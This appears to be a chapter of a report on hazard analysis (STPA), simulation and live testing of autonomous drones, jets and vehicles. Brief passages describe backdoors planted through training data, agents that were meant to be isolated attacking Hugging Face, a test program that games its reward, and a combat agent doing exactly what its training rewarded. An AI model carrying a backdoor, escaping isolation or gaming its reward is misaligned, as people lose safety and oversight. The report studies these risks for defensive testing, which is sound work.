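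**Step 1: losses and hazards.** The analysts list the losses they want to prevent. For the drone, these are death or injury, damage to property, and an intruder getting past because nobody was watching. They then list hazards, which in STPA are states of the whole system that could lead to at least one of these losses. The drone could leave its approved airspace, come too close to another aircraft, have too little battery to reach a landing site, or leave part of the boundary unwatched. The analysts then reverse each hazard to get a constraint, such as "the drone must always have enough battery to reach a landing site".

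In step 2, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. The base's air traffic controller is at the top and can tell the operator to clear the airspace. The operator can send the drone a patrol route or a recall, and the drone's flight software commands its motors. Information flows back up from the sensors to the software, and from the software to the operator's screen. Each controller has a process model, which is its picture of the current situation. The flight software's process model consists of stored values for position, battery charge and link status, while the operator's is their understanding of what is happening. A command that is sensible according to the process model can be dangerous if the model is wrong.

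**Step 3: unsafe control actions.** The analysts take each command in the diagram and ask when it could cause a hazard. It can do so in four ways:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided when needed | The operator does not send a recall when a helicopter enters the patrol area | Too close to another aircraft |
| Provided when unsafe | The flight software orders a geofence stop when the drone is outside the fence and flying home | Remains outside approved airspace |
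| Too early, too late or out of order | The flight software orders a geofence stop too late for the drone to halt inside the fence in a tailwind | Leaves approved airspace |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The flight software ends a lost-link return when the signal comes back, before the drone has reached home | Too little battery to reach a landing site |

Each entry specifies the circumstances, because a geofence stop is dangerous only in some of them. Engineers can often check an entry with simple arithmetic. If the drone cruises at 20 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop, which fits within the 50-metre margin. A tailwind of 10 metres per second raises its ground speed to 30 metres per second. With the same braking, it needs 90 metres to stop and crosses the fence.

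In step 4, the analysts develop loss scenarios, which explain why a controller would give each unsafe command. Suppose part of the patrol route runs behind a hill that blocks the radio. The drone loses the signal there, carries on for 30 seconds and turns for home. After another 30 seconds it regains the signal, so its software ends the return and resumes the patrol, which takes it back behind the hill. Each loop lasts a minute and uses, say, 2% of the battery. If the drone reaches the hill with 60% charge and needs 25% to get home, after 18 loops it no longer has enough charge to return. The operator's screen shows "on patrol" every time the link returns, so the operator may see no reason to send a recall.

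The geofence can also trap the drone. A tailwind carries it 80 metres past the fence, and the operator sends a recall. When the drone comes within 50 metres of the fence on its way back, the software stops the drone and turns it away from the base, because the software checks the distance to the fence but not which side the drone is on. The recall turns the drone round again, and it flies back and forth until the battery is empty.

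Neither scenario involves a broken part. Each leads directly to a requirement and a test:

| | Radio shadow | Geofence trap |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Once a lost-link return has begun, the drone shall continue home unless the operator orders it to resume the patrol and the battery can cover both the patrol and the trip home | When the drone is outside the geofence, the software shall block only movements that take it further out |
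| Test | Repeatedly cut the radio link for 40 seconds and restore it for 10, with little more battery than the trip home needs | Draw a geofence over empty ground, start the drone 80 metres outside it and send a recall |
| Pass | The drone keeps flying home each time the signal returns | The drone crosses the fence without turning away |

A test plan that checked each safety function separately would probably miss both faults. The lost-link routine works if testers switch the radio off and leave it off, and the geofence works if the drone starts inside it.

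A scenario can also begin with a correct command that has no effect, for example when an enemy jams the recall signal. Crombie (2025) applied STPA to an AI system that processes language and found 86 scenarios that did not depend on an unsafe command. The system failed to carry out a command in 23 of them and carried one out improperly in 33. The other 30 arose in the controlled process. Crombie proposed more than 100 remedies, including changes to design reviews and model training.

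STPA treats operators as controllers too, which helps analysts find misunderstandings between people and machines. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes an autonomous aircraft that aborts a landing when it has too little fuel to try again. Its software estimates the crosswind from how far the aircraft slips sideways at altitude, because the designers thought a separate measurement was redundant. The operator has a report that the wind on the ground is acceptable and expects the aircraft to land. After the abort, the operator requests another landing, which the software also aborts. The aircraft may run out of fuel before the operator thinks of forcing a landing.

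### A jet flown by a neural network

In July 2023 the US Air Force flew an XQ-58A, an uncrewed jet, under the control of neural networks. According to Bowers and Thomas, this was the first test flight in which machine-learning agents flew a drone from the largest US size class. Developers had trained the agents by reinforcement learning in simulation. The agents received data on the aircraft's state, its safety limits and nearby objects, and they controlled its roll rate, its throttle and how hard it pulled up or pushed down. Separate programmes had developed the aircraft and the agents before engineers combined them.

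Ryan Bowers, a flight test engineer, and Thomas applied STPA after the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews but before the flight. MIT AeroAstro's *“Safety implications of autonomous vehicles” wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium* reports that they presented the study in October 2023 to the Society of Flight Test Engineers, which named it the best paper of its symposium. The analysis took 11 days over three sessions, including training in the method. The first session covered only the aircraft, and the other two added the agents.

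The team treated the neural network as a black box that might issue any command at any time, and asked whether the safeguards around it could handle that, rather than trying to predict what it would do. Their diagram included the people who could intervene: a test conductor, a remote pilot, an operator for the autonomy software and the pilot of a nearby chase aircraft. It also included software that clipped the network's commands to permitted ranges and a mechanism that switched the network off if the aircraft exceeded its speed or altitude limits.

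The team found gaps in most of these safeguards. The command limiters checked each command separately, so they would pass a combination of commands that the aircraft could not withstand. For example, a sharp pull during a fast roll loads one wing more than the other, and may overstress an aircraft that could safely do either manoeuvre alone. The limiters also did not account for earlier commands, so an agent could roll left and right in ever wider swings without any single command breaking a limit.

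Testers could not easily change the limits that triggered the automatic switch-off, so they could test it only by flying the aircraft to its real limits. With adjustable limits, they could have set an artificial floor at a safe height and flown through it. The remote pilot also had no direct indication of whether the agent was in control, and the display might show "autonomy mode" when it was not. MIT AeroAstro describes the possible results of such confusion as catastrophic.

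The fourth finding was that an automatic manoeuvre, meant to make the handover from agent to pilot safe, introduced new risks. The manoeuvre levelled the aircraft and held its speed. In the team's diagram, it receives no information about nearby aircraft, so it could level the jet into the path of the chase plane.

According to the Department of Defense guidebook, the team found 50 safety-critical issues that the mandatory reviews had missed, which led to 49 changes to the flight test procedures. The study is good evidence that those reviews were not enough for this aircraft. It is weaker evidence that STPA caused the improvement, because no second team spent 11 days analysing the same aircraft with an older method. The count also depends on how analysts separate one issue from another, and nobody knows how many of the 50 would have caused an accident.

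Almost all the remedies came from the bottom of the standard's ranking because they changed what people do rather than how the aircraft works. Bowers and Thomas acknowledge that some issues needed "band-aids" because the design was already fixed, and they recommend doing STPA during design, when engineers could have given the pilot a clear indicator of who was flying instead of a procedure for working it out.

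### Comparisons with older methods

*An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator*, by McCafferty and Bumgardner, two US Air Force authors at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, compares STPA with the hazard worksheets that flight testers normally use. The aircraft was a remotely piloted 1:8.5 scale model of an Airbus A320 with six electric propellers. They examined 33 control actions and found 73 ways these could be unsafe. They judged that STPA took significantly longer than the traditional method but was likely to identify more risks and produce more thorough remedies. However, they were judging their own work and did not publish a count of the risks each method found.

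One of their findings closely resembles a problem on the XQ-58A. An indicator on the operator's display showed that the guidance system was healthy and could take control, but not whether it had done so. Two teams found the same kind of confusion between person and machine on very different aircraft, which suggests that the method directs analysts towards such problems. Older methods that examine a system part by part are less likely to find this problem, because the indicator works as designed.

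Drawing the control structure was useful in itself because it exposed a discrepancy in the documentation. The documents indicated that the model's flaps moved when it rolled, but members of the Dutch team all insisted that they did not. The engineer who had programmed the controller then confirmed that the command was in the code but disabled. Without this discussion, anyone planning tests from the documents would have expected the flaps to move.

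Sulaman and colleagues made a more direct comparison in 2019, using a collision avoidance system for cars. They applied STPA and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts examine how each part of a system could fail and what would happen next. Both methods found hazards of nearly every type, but FMEA found more that came from component failures, and STPA found more that came from software. This supports using both, since an aircraft with excellent control logic can still crash because of a cracked propeller. McCafferty and Bumgardner also found STPA weak at identifying specific hardware faults, and they could not use it to determine whether their team had chosen the right batteries. They relied on an earlier analysis for component failures.

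### Analysts, probabilities and imagination

The Department of Defense guidebook warns that the quality of STPA results may vary widely depending on the analysts' skill and whether experts who know the system take part. On the patrol drone, a radio engineer would think of the hill immediately, while a software engineer might assume that a lost link stays lost. Bowers and Thomas recommend at least five days for a detailed analysis, with testers, operators and system experts in the room. A programme could also have two teams analyse the same system separately and compare their lists. A large difference would show that both lists were probably incomplete.

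STPA also produces no probabilities, which McCafferty and Bumgardner describe as intentional. Its developers believe numerical estimates of future events give a false sense of accuracy. The omission also helped the Dutch team, because nobody could dismiss a scenario by saying that an operator would never take a particular action. They had to ask what false information might make the action look sensible.

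But a programme manager with 73 unsafe control actions and money to fix 20 has to rank them. STPA does not distinguish between a scenario that will occur every week and one that needs a freak storm. The military standard's risk matrix also requires a probability, which STPA does not provide. This matters less for software, because the standard already bases the amount of analysis on severity and degree of control, and STPA supplies much of the information needed to judge both. For weather, radio coverage and human error, engineers can often collect real frequency data, such as how many minutes per patrol the hill blocks the signal. These data show which scenarios deserve attention first, although they do not give the probability of a crash.

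The most serious objection is that analysts can list only the hazards they can imagine. The four types of unsafe control action help by making analysts consider every command in four ways. With 33 control actions, that gives 132 questions, which a team can finish. But to answer each question, analysts must work out when a command would be unsafe, and the number of possible circumstances has no limit. An analyst who has never heard of radio shadows may consider the lost-link routine in all four ways and still miss the loop behind the hill.

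Analysts may also discard too much. The Dutch team removed unsafe actions that depended on several failures, or on an earlier unsafe action, to focus on remedies for each controller. This rule would have removed the patrol drone's geofence trap, which begins only after the drone has crossed the fence. It might also have removed the combination that killed the Tornado crew in 2003, when a silent IFF fault coincided with missing radio equipment and overly broad missile criteria.

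The XQ-58A team treated the AI as a black box that might do anything. This partly avoids the problem of having to imagine failures in advance, because analysts do not need to foresee why a neural network would dive at the ground if a safeguard stops every dive in time. The approach works when a small set of safeguards can separate safe commands from unsafe ones. It would work less well for an autonomous weapon, because the command to fire is the same whether the target is an enemy tank or a friendly one, and a safeguard would have to identify the target to tell the two cases apart.

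### Hazard methods for learned components

Several researchers have adapted hazard analysis to machine learning. Hobbs (2022) applied STPA to a drone that uses a neural network to fly in formation with a crewed aircraft. Hobbs wanted to determine which limits a separate monitor should enforce to prevent collisions and keep the drone inside a geofence. The analysis covered the links between the ground station, the lead aircraft and the drone, as well as the drone's internal parts. The neural network was therefore only one of several places where an unsafe command could start.

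Other methods look more closely at the learned component's output. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose six questions for each point where an AI passes information to a person:

- **Accuracy:** how likely is an acceptable answer?
- **Bias:** do the unacceptable answers follow a pattern?
- **Variability:** does the same input always produce the same answer?
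- **Stability:** how much does the answer change after a small change in the input?
- **Uncertainty:** how does the system handle doubtful inputs and report its own confidence?
- **Robustness:** does performance decline gradually near the edge of the conditions it was built for?

The analysts then trace each possible failure back to its causes and forward to its effects. In the paper's invented example, an AI recommends where to place an aircraft that must make an unplanned landing in an airport's landing queue. Small changes in the data keep changing the recommended order, and the air traffic controller cannot follow it in time. The controller may then ignore the AI even when it is right, or accept its advice without understanding it. An accuracy score would not reveal this problem, because each recommendation might be acceptable by itself.

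The question about stability might have helped Uber before the Tempe crash by giving an engineer reason to examine what the software did each time it reclassified an object. But Larwood and colleagues illustrate their method only on an imaginary system, so it has not yet been shown to find faults that engineers would otherwise miss.

Language-model agents are a harder case, because an analysis by control actions needs a list of what the system can do. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) evaluates the method for the most advanced AI models, and notes that the companies building them do not describe in any detail a structured approach to identifying hazards. STPA could help such a company examine who can stop an agent, what information that person receives and how late it might arrive. But a control diagram normally shows only the channels that the analysts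 know about. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face from one another, so a diagram of the intended design would have had no line between them. Analysts could add such lines by asking what would happen if each pair of agents found a way to communicate, and then have testers check whether they can.

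## Testing in simulation

A hazard analysis gives testers a list of dangerous situations to try, but each situation has many versions. Whether the patrol drone gets caught in the loop behind the hill depends on the shape of the hill, the route, the wind and the battery charge. Testers can fly only a few of these versions with a real drone, so they have to simulate the rest.

### Why most tests are simulated

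In November 2017, engineers testing a small underwater vehicle at the US Navy's range at Keyport, Washington, had time for 24 runs in the water. They had already completed about 123,000 runs in simulation. A run in the water took up to half an hour. At that length, the simulated runs would have taken one real vehicle about seven years of continuous operation. The vehicle broke a safety rule in 57% of the simulated runs, and finding those failures with real hardware would have been expensive.

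The Department of Defense guidebook still describes simulation as a complement to live testing and warns against relying on it too much. It recommends government-owned simulators, so that a system's developer does not also control the test. Testers should run the system's actual software inside the simulator where practical. A manufacturer may refuse to hand over that software, so officials may have to negotiate access in the contract.

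Simulators save time mainly by running faster than real time, but some decision software works properly only at normal speed. Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, proposes training a second program to imitate the real software and testing the faster imitation instead. The imitation may make its own mistakes, so testers would have to check any important result on the real software.

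### Live, virtual and constructive testing

Testers can also put real and simulated participants into the same exercise. In live, virtual and constructive testing, "live" participants are real people and real machines, "virtual" ones are real people operating simulated machines, and "constructive" ones are simulated people operating simulated machines.

Testers could fly the real patrol drone over an empty field while a pilot in a simulator flies a helicopter towards it and a computer generates twenty intruders on the ground. The drone receives the helicopter's position as data and must avoid a collision. Nobody is hurt if it turns the wrong way. But its camera captures only empty sky, so the test cannot show whether the drone would have detected a real helicopter.

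Connecting the parts of a simulation is difficult. In the guidebook's example, Unity and Unreal Engine, two software packages for building simulated worlds, handle rotation differently. An error in converting between them could make a helicopter that is banking left appear to bank right, and testers might blame the drone for its response.

### Random variation

The simplest way to look for bad behaviour is to vary the conditions at random. In automatic domain randomisation, software changes conditions such as light, wind and obstacle positions between runs. According to the guidebook, this produces scenarios that testers might overlook. Developers also use randomisation in training, to stop a system from relying on quirks of one simulated world.

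Random variation finds rare failures slowly. If a truck fails in one out of 10,000 combinations of conditions, there is only a 63% chance that 10,000 random runs will include a failure. The runs also cover only the conditions people choose to vary, within the ranges they set. If the simulated radio works everywhere, no number of runs will produce the patrol drone's loop.

To forecast how often a system will fail in service, testers have to weight the results of random simulation runs by how often each condition occurs in service. If the software picks every wind speed from calm to gale equally often, gales will be far more common in the simulator than over the air base, so the unweighted share of failed runs is not a forecast.

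### Adaptive search

Adaptive search uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next ones. Suppose the supply truck stops for a pedestrian whenever visibility is above some threshold between 0 and 1,000 metres. Testers who test visibility at one-metre intervals need about 1,000 runs to locate the threshold to the nearest metre. If they start at 500 metres, move to 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keep halving the gap, they need ten runs.

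Halving works for one condition with one threshold. For systems with many conditions, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory developed the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT). Despite the word "adversarial", it does not simulate an enemy. It looks for performance boundaries, which are places where a small change in the scenario causes a large change in the result. In one example, a slight shift in an obstacle's position decides whether an underwater vehicle hits it or gives up and goes home. The search has four steps:

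1. Engineers choose which conditions to vary and how to score each run.
2. The tool runs a first batch of scenarios.
3. It fits a statistical model to the results and picks new scenarios where nearby results differ widely and where it has few runs so far. It repeats this step many times.
4. It groups the runs by result and pairs up scenarios that are close together but ended differently.

The pairs help engineers find causes. In one pair, a simulated underwater vehicle had to survey three areas, surface to transmit its data within a set time, and return without entering a forbidden zone. With the longer time limit, it spent too much fuel trying to get round a barrier, left the survey unfinished and returned safely. With a slightly shorter limit, it stopped trying to get round the barrier sooner and had enough fuel to finish the survey, but then became trapped between the barrier and the forbidden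 zone. As its fuel ran low, its safety routine sent it home through the forbidden zone, a result that a designer would be unlikely to expect from a shorter time limit.

Mullins compared the adaptive search with scenarios spread evenly over the same 18 conditions, using more than 850,000 valid runs for each method. The adaptive search raised the share of runs near each of the rarer boundaries by at least half, but the average run was only about 10% closer to a boundary. The developers had deliberately given the vehicle poor decision-making to produce a good mix of results. The comparison therefore shows that the search works on a system with many faults, but it is weaker evidence about a well-designed system with one rare fault.

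Each added condition makes the search harder. On artificial test problems, the adaptive search mapped the boundaries of a system with two conditions in fewer than 1,000 runs. With three conditions, it needed more than 10,000 runs to cover 90% of the boundaries, and the other methods had covered only about half as much by then.

Random variation makes the boundaries between outcomes less clear. In *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019) added random currents and navigation errors to the simulator and ran 40,000 scenarios ten times each. In three runs of the same scenario, the vehicle once succeeded completely, once returned safely without finishing the mission, and once finished the mission but committed a safety violation. In tests on artificial systems with similar noise, the adaptive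 search's advantage shrank as the noise increased, until it did no better than evenly spaced sampling.

A vehicle that drifts a few metres into a forbidden zone fails a pass-or-fail test, although it may have made the same decisions as one that just misses the zone. The remedy was to also look at measurements, such as the vehicle's closest distance to a waypoint. Boundaries based on distances stayed in place even when navigation errors were so large that the vehicle kept missing its target. Engineers could then see that its decision-making was stable but its navigation was unreliable and needed fixing.

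### Adversarial testing

In adversarial testing, people or programs play an enemy that deliberately looks for a system's weaknesses. The guidebook describes simulated opponents that do this, and recommends repeating the exercise as testers learn more about the system.

The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, recommends red teams, groups that play the attacker. A red team might try camouflage and decoys, tamper with training data, or break into the surrounding network. The report notes that ordinary software and network weaknesses often matter more than attacks designed specifically for AI. A red team that focuses on fooling the image classifier could therefore miss more important weaknesses.

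This approach is limited when it comes to backdoors. An attacker who tampers with the training data can plant a backdoor that leaves the system behaving normally until a particular trigger appears, and according to the National Academies, testing every possible trigger is intractable. Testers can instead make the AI fail through a simulated backdoor and check whether a separate monitor detects the failure.

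A program that plays the enemy needs limits on what it can do. If it is rewarded only for making the truck crash, it may learn to put a simulated pedestrian half a metre in front of the wheels, where no driver could avoid a collision. Testers learn more if they count only the crashes that a competent driver would have prevented. But limits that are too strict may rule out a tactic that a real enemy would use.

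### When the simulator leaves out what matters

These searches can find only the failures that the simulator can produce. Engineers usually validate a simulator by comparing its predictions with live data, and the guidebook calls for comparing the spread of results as well as the average. Suppose simulated and real trucks both stop in 25 metres on average, but the standard deviation is 1 metre in simulation and 5 metres in live tests. If stopping distances are normally distributed, about 16% of the real stops will exceed a 30-metre limit that the simulated trucks almost never reach.

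Wojton and Porter point out that such comparisons can miss a simulator's failure to vary something the system bases its decisions on. Suppose an autonomous vehicle uses the angle of a tank's gun barrel to judge whether the tank is a threat. A simulator may reproduce the vehicle's sensors accurately, down to how light reflects off the armour, but show every tank with its barrel at the same angle. An engineer who checks the sensor physics will find nothing wrong. Testers can then vary the weather, the terrain and the number of tanks in 10,000 runs without ever changing the barrel angle.

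The simulator and the decision model of the vehicle depend on each other. Testers need the decision model to know that the simulator should include barrel angle. To test the model on a real vehicle, they first need permission to run the vehicle live, and safety officials will want simulation results before they give it.

### Trying to disprove the decision model

Wojton and Porter's answer is to improve both in a loop, starting with low-risk tests:

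1. Testers draw up a first decision model from the system's design, from its training data, or by feeding inputs to its parts and recording what comes out.
2. They check that the simulator varies every feature in the model.
3. They run simulated scenarios chosen to prove the model wrong.
4. If the model survives, the vehicle gets a limited safety release, and testers try to prove the model wrong in live trials.
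5. They compare the live results with the simulated ones, correct the model or the simulator, and go round again with riskier tests.

For the vehicle that watches for tanks, the first model might be that it treats every tank as a threat. Every simulated run fits this model because the simulator's tanks have fixed barrels. In a live trial, a tank drives past with its gun pointing backwards, and the vehicle does not react. The testers then add barrel angle to the simulator and find that the vehicle reacts only when the gun points within 20 degrees of it. They can check this with a few live runs at 15 and 25 degrees, which are the most likely to expose a mistake.

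The difficulty of obtaining a first model depends on the system's design. If separate modules detect edges, build shapes and identify objects, testers can check each one and combine the results. If the first module is right 95% of the time, and the second is right 95% of the time when it gets correct input, the pair is right at least 90% of the time. Wojton and Porter expect a single large neural network to need far more data, which may be expensive to collect. Some techniques highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output, but these may not be enough for a fully autonomous vehicle, because its decisions change what its sensors detect next.

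### How much agreement a few live runs can show

Wojton and Porter suggest calculating the difference between live and simulated success rates in each condition, and give ten percentage points either way as an example of an acceptable gap. Suppose a simulator predicts that the supply truck will complete 96% of its deliveries, and testers have time for 20 live runs. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true success rates that fit the live result:

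| Live successes out of 20 | Live success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 80% | 56% to 94% |
| 19 | 95% | 75% to nearly 100% |
| 20 | 100% | 83% to 100% |

Sixteen successes are inconsistent with the simulator's prediction of 96%, which lies outside the interval. If the prediction were right, a result this bad or worse would occur less than 1% of the time. The testers should look for what the simulator leaves out before they use it for anything else.

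Nineteen successes in 20 live runs is close to the predicted rate of 96% but does not confirm it, because the truck's true success rate could be as low as 75%. Even if all 20 runs had succeeded, the true rate could be as low as 83%, still more than ten points below the prediction. In this example, 20 live runs are too few to confirm that the simulator is accurate to within ten points, though they can show that it is wrong.

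Testers also need to compare simulated and live results separately for each condition, as Wojton and Porter propose. If the simulator is too pessimistic about tarmac and too optimistic about mud, the two errors may cancel out in the overall figure, and an army that relies on that figure could find that the system performs worse in mud than expected. But dividing 20 runs among four conditions leaves only five for each, from which testers can learn very little.

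### Simulating many systems together

Simulation is often the only practical way to look for emergent behaviour, because few programmes can spare twenty trucks and their crews for months. If each truck in a convoy reduces its speed by 10% more than the truck in front of it did, a tester who watches two trucks will see nothing alarming. But the effect multiplies with each truck. When the first truck slows by 1 metre per second, the twentieth slows by 1.1^19, or about 6 metres per second, and may stop on an open road.

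A simulation of the whole convoy would reveal this if the model of each truck is accurate. The last truck slows by only 2.5 metres per second if the true figure is 5%, but would have to slow by 14 if it is 15%. A test of one truck could easily miss an error of five percentage points, yet an error of that size greatly changes the result for the convoy.

Wojton and Porter recommend that testers first analyse which units communicate with each other, to narrow down the combinations worth simulating. Testers would then use the simulations to choose scenarios for live exercises, and use the exercises to check the simulations. The plan is sensible, but Wojton and Porter report no trial of it. The guidebook also recommends simulating swarms and mixed teams of people and machines, but acknowledges that engineers have to trade detail for speed when many systems interact. If the systems come from rival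 manufacturers, testers would also need each company's software in the same simulator.

### From the simulator to the real vehicle

Engineers call the difference between simulated and real behaviour the reality gap. The Keyport trial measured it directly. From the simulated runs, Mullins and his colleagues chose five pairs of scenarios, each pair on opposite sides of a performance boundary. They then simulated 2,000 small variations of each scenario to see what else might happen nearby. Finally they ran the scenarios in the water with an Iver2, a torpedo-shaped vehicle about a metre and a half long:

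| Behaviour at the boundary | Result in the water |
|---|---|
| Enters a forbidden zone close to a waypoint | Matched the simulation |
| Abandons a waypoint close to a forbidden zone | Did so, but the rest of the route differed |
| Cuts its survey short to transmit on time | Both scenarios fell on the same side of the boundary until the testers adjusted them |
| Returns to finish its survey after transmitting | Both scenarios fell on the same side of the boundary until the testers adjusted them |
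| Transmits before it starts its survey | Matched the simulation, in a single attempt because of bad weather |

The simulated and real results differed mainly because the simulator's tidal data had almost no relation to the real currents and the vehicle did not travel at the simulated speed. Both errors shifted all the results in the same direction, so the boundaries existed but were not where the simulator had placed them. Decisions that depended on time or fuel were affected most.

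Mullins concludes that the trial validated the simulation, because the vehicle showed every behaviour the team was looking for. This is fair as a claim about which behaviours exist, but the simulation correctly predicted what the vehicle would do, without qualification, in two of the five scenarios. The extra variations had included the vehicle's behaviour in the other three, but they predicted several possible behaviours for each scenario, which makes a match more likely. The trial also did not test perception, because the Iver2 had no sonar that could detect obstacles. The forbidden zones existed only in software, and a simulated sonar reported them.

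Behaviour that a machine learns in simulation can also carry over to the real world. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues described in *Nature* a small racing drone whose controller was trained in a simulator by reinforcement learning. The drone won 15 of 25 races against three champion human pilots on a real indoor course. Before finishing the training, the researchers flew the real drone, measured how its movements and position estimates differed from the simulated ones, and built those differences into the simulator.

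This is strong evidence that training in a well-corrected simulator can give a real vehicle a difficult skill. But the drone flew a fixed course that its designers had measured, and they acknowledged it could fail if its surroundings looked different from those in training, for example under different lighting. A military drone has to fly over ground that nobody has measured, where an enemy may have changed how things look.

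## Flight tests, sea trials and exercises

Only a live test can show how a machine behaves in surroundings that nobody has modelled, but a fault during the test can injure someone. Testers limit the danger by starting with easy conditions, keeping people clear of the machine and having a way to stop it.

### Making a live test safe

Testers first approve a system for a narrow operating envelope and then widen it one step at a time. Before each step they predict the result, and if the measurement differs from the prediction, they stop and find out why.

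Suppose the patrol drone has 50 metres in which to stop before it crosses its geofence. Its designers expect it to brake at 5 metres per second squared as soon as the software gives the order:

| Speed | Predicted stopping distance | Measured stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 metres per second | 10 metres | 16 metres |
| 15 metres per second | 22.5 metres | 31.5 metres |
| 20 metres per second | 40 metres | Not yet flown |

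The drone needs 6 metres more than predicted to stop at the lowest speed and 9 metres more at the next. A delay of 0.6 seconds before braking would explain both differences. At 20 metres per second, the same delay would add 12 metres, and the drone would stop 2 metres beyond the fence. The testers can correct the delay before they fly at that speed.

Testers can predict stopping distance because it changes smoothly with speed. A learned agent's choices may change abruptly when conditions change only slightly, so its testers need safeguards that work whatever it decides.

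One safeguard is a safety pilot, who sits in the aircraft or at a ground station and takes over if something goes wrong. This helps only if the pilot has time to notice and react. Another safeguard is a test range, an area of land, sea or air from which officials exclude other traffic. An uncrewed aircraft that could leave the range may also carry a flight termination system, separate equipment that brings it down on command or after it loses contact.

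Safety officers have to terminate a flight while the aircraft is still well inside the boundary. Ignoring air resistance, an aircraft flying at 200 metres per second at a height of 3,000 metres takes about 25 seconds to fall to the ground and travels about 5 kilometres forward in that time. If the officer takes three seconds to decide, it travels another 600 metres. Switching off the engine alone could let the aircraft travel much further, because one that glides 10 metres forward for every metre it sinks would cover 30 kilometres. Some termination systems therefore force the aircraft into a spin or a dive.

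### Learned agents in the X-62A

The US Air Force's X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 whose flight controls can imitate those of other aircraft. In December 2022 it became the first full-scale fighter flown by agents trained with machine learning. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the agents went from flying simulated F-16s to flying a real one in less than three years.

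The Air Force Research Laboratory counted 12 test flights between 1 and 16 December. Its own agents fought a simulated enemy beyond visual range, while agents from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme practised dogfighting against computer-generated opponents. Because these opponents were not real aircraft, an agent that misjudged its distance from one could not collide with it.

The ACE programme had made 21 flights by September 2023, when the X-62A fought a crewed F-16. Over those flights, engineers made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). That is about 4,800 lines per flight on average. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily.

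Changes on this scale weaken the case for stepwise testing, because if engineers retrain an agent overnight, the previous day's good flight is evidence about a different agent. The Air Force's Test Pilot School could accept the changes because it did not alter the aircraft's older safety system, a form of runtime assurance. Engineers first proved this system in the late 1990s, and The Air Current reports that it monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot.

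Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that a trip can be disconcerting because "things still look like they're going bad initially". The school still rated all of these flights as low risk, meaning the test added no risk beyond that of flying an F-16 normally.

The pilots also built up to the crewed dogfight in stages. The X-62A first flew defensive manoeuvres against the other aircraft, then offensive ones, and finally approached it nose to nose. The two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds apart. A safety pilot could have done little about a sudden turn towards the other jet at that distance, so safety depended more on the earlier stages and the automatic limits than on quick reactions.

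Kohler reports that safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. According to The War Zone, a video about DARPA's programme also claims that the agents broke none of the training rules that keep human pilots safe. The agent that won the 2020 AlphaDogfight contest had not learned those rules, The Washington Times (2024) notes, so developers appear to have closed a known gap in the specification. But Kohler's claim covers only the pilots' own switch. He does not say how often the automatic trips disconnected an agent, which would better indicate how often the agents approached danger. Neither the Air Force laboratory nor DARPA revealed who won the dogfights.

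### What the simulator had missed

The flights exposed at least one behaviour that had caused no trouble in simulation. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* reports that its agent closed in too aggressively when lining up a gun shot. Pilots suggested a rule of thumb limiting closing speed according to distance from the target. For example, a limit of one knot for every 10 feet of distance would always leave about six seconds before a collision. Engineers added the rule to the agent's training, and Shield AI says the agent's precision and safety improved immediately.

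Shield AI sells the software and gives no measurements, so its account is better evidence that the behaviour existed than that the company has fixed it. The case does show why pilots need to watch live flights. The agent was doing what its training had rewarded, and an engineer who looked only at its hits would have had no reason to object.

Other weaknesses could not have appeared, because the flights did not include the conditions that would expose them. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, lists real sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents and any mission other than air combat among the things the X-62A lacked.

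The Air Force has since added a real sensor. In trials in 2026, agents used live infrared data to find and approach another aircraft, and DefenseScoop's *Air Force Test Pilot School* reports 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights. The Air Force Test Center has also put another company's agent on the X-62A and tested stricter rules for keeping autonomous vehicles within limits that users set. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a week of flights in September 2024 in which a human pilot tried to push the X-62A past such limits, which held at all 14 test points.

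The X-62A's flights do not qualify an agent to fly without the safeguards. In 2024 Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, said that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify learned agents for flight-critical systems. The X-62A's record is strong evidence that testers can try unproven agents safely in that aircraft. It is much weaker evidence that they can do so in a drone, which has no pilot on board to take control when a safety trip occurs.

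### Collaborative combat aircraft

The Air Force is developing drones called collaborative combat aircraft, which are meant to fly alongside crewed fighters and take directions from their pilots. General Atomics builds the YFQ-42A and Anduril the YFQ-44A. Each has flight software that does the basic flying and separate mission software, the "AI pilot", that turns an operator's general directions into manoeuvres. Taylor's *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software* describes a flight of more than four hours in which a person on the ground switched on the YFQ-42A's mission software and sent it commands.

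On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off from a company airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". The company changed the software, and YFQ-42A flights had resumed by 21 May.

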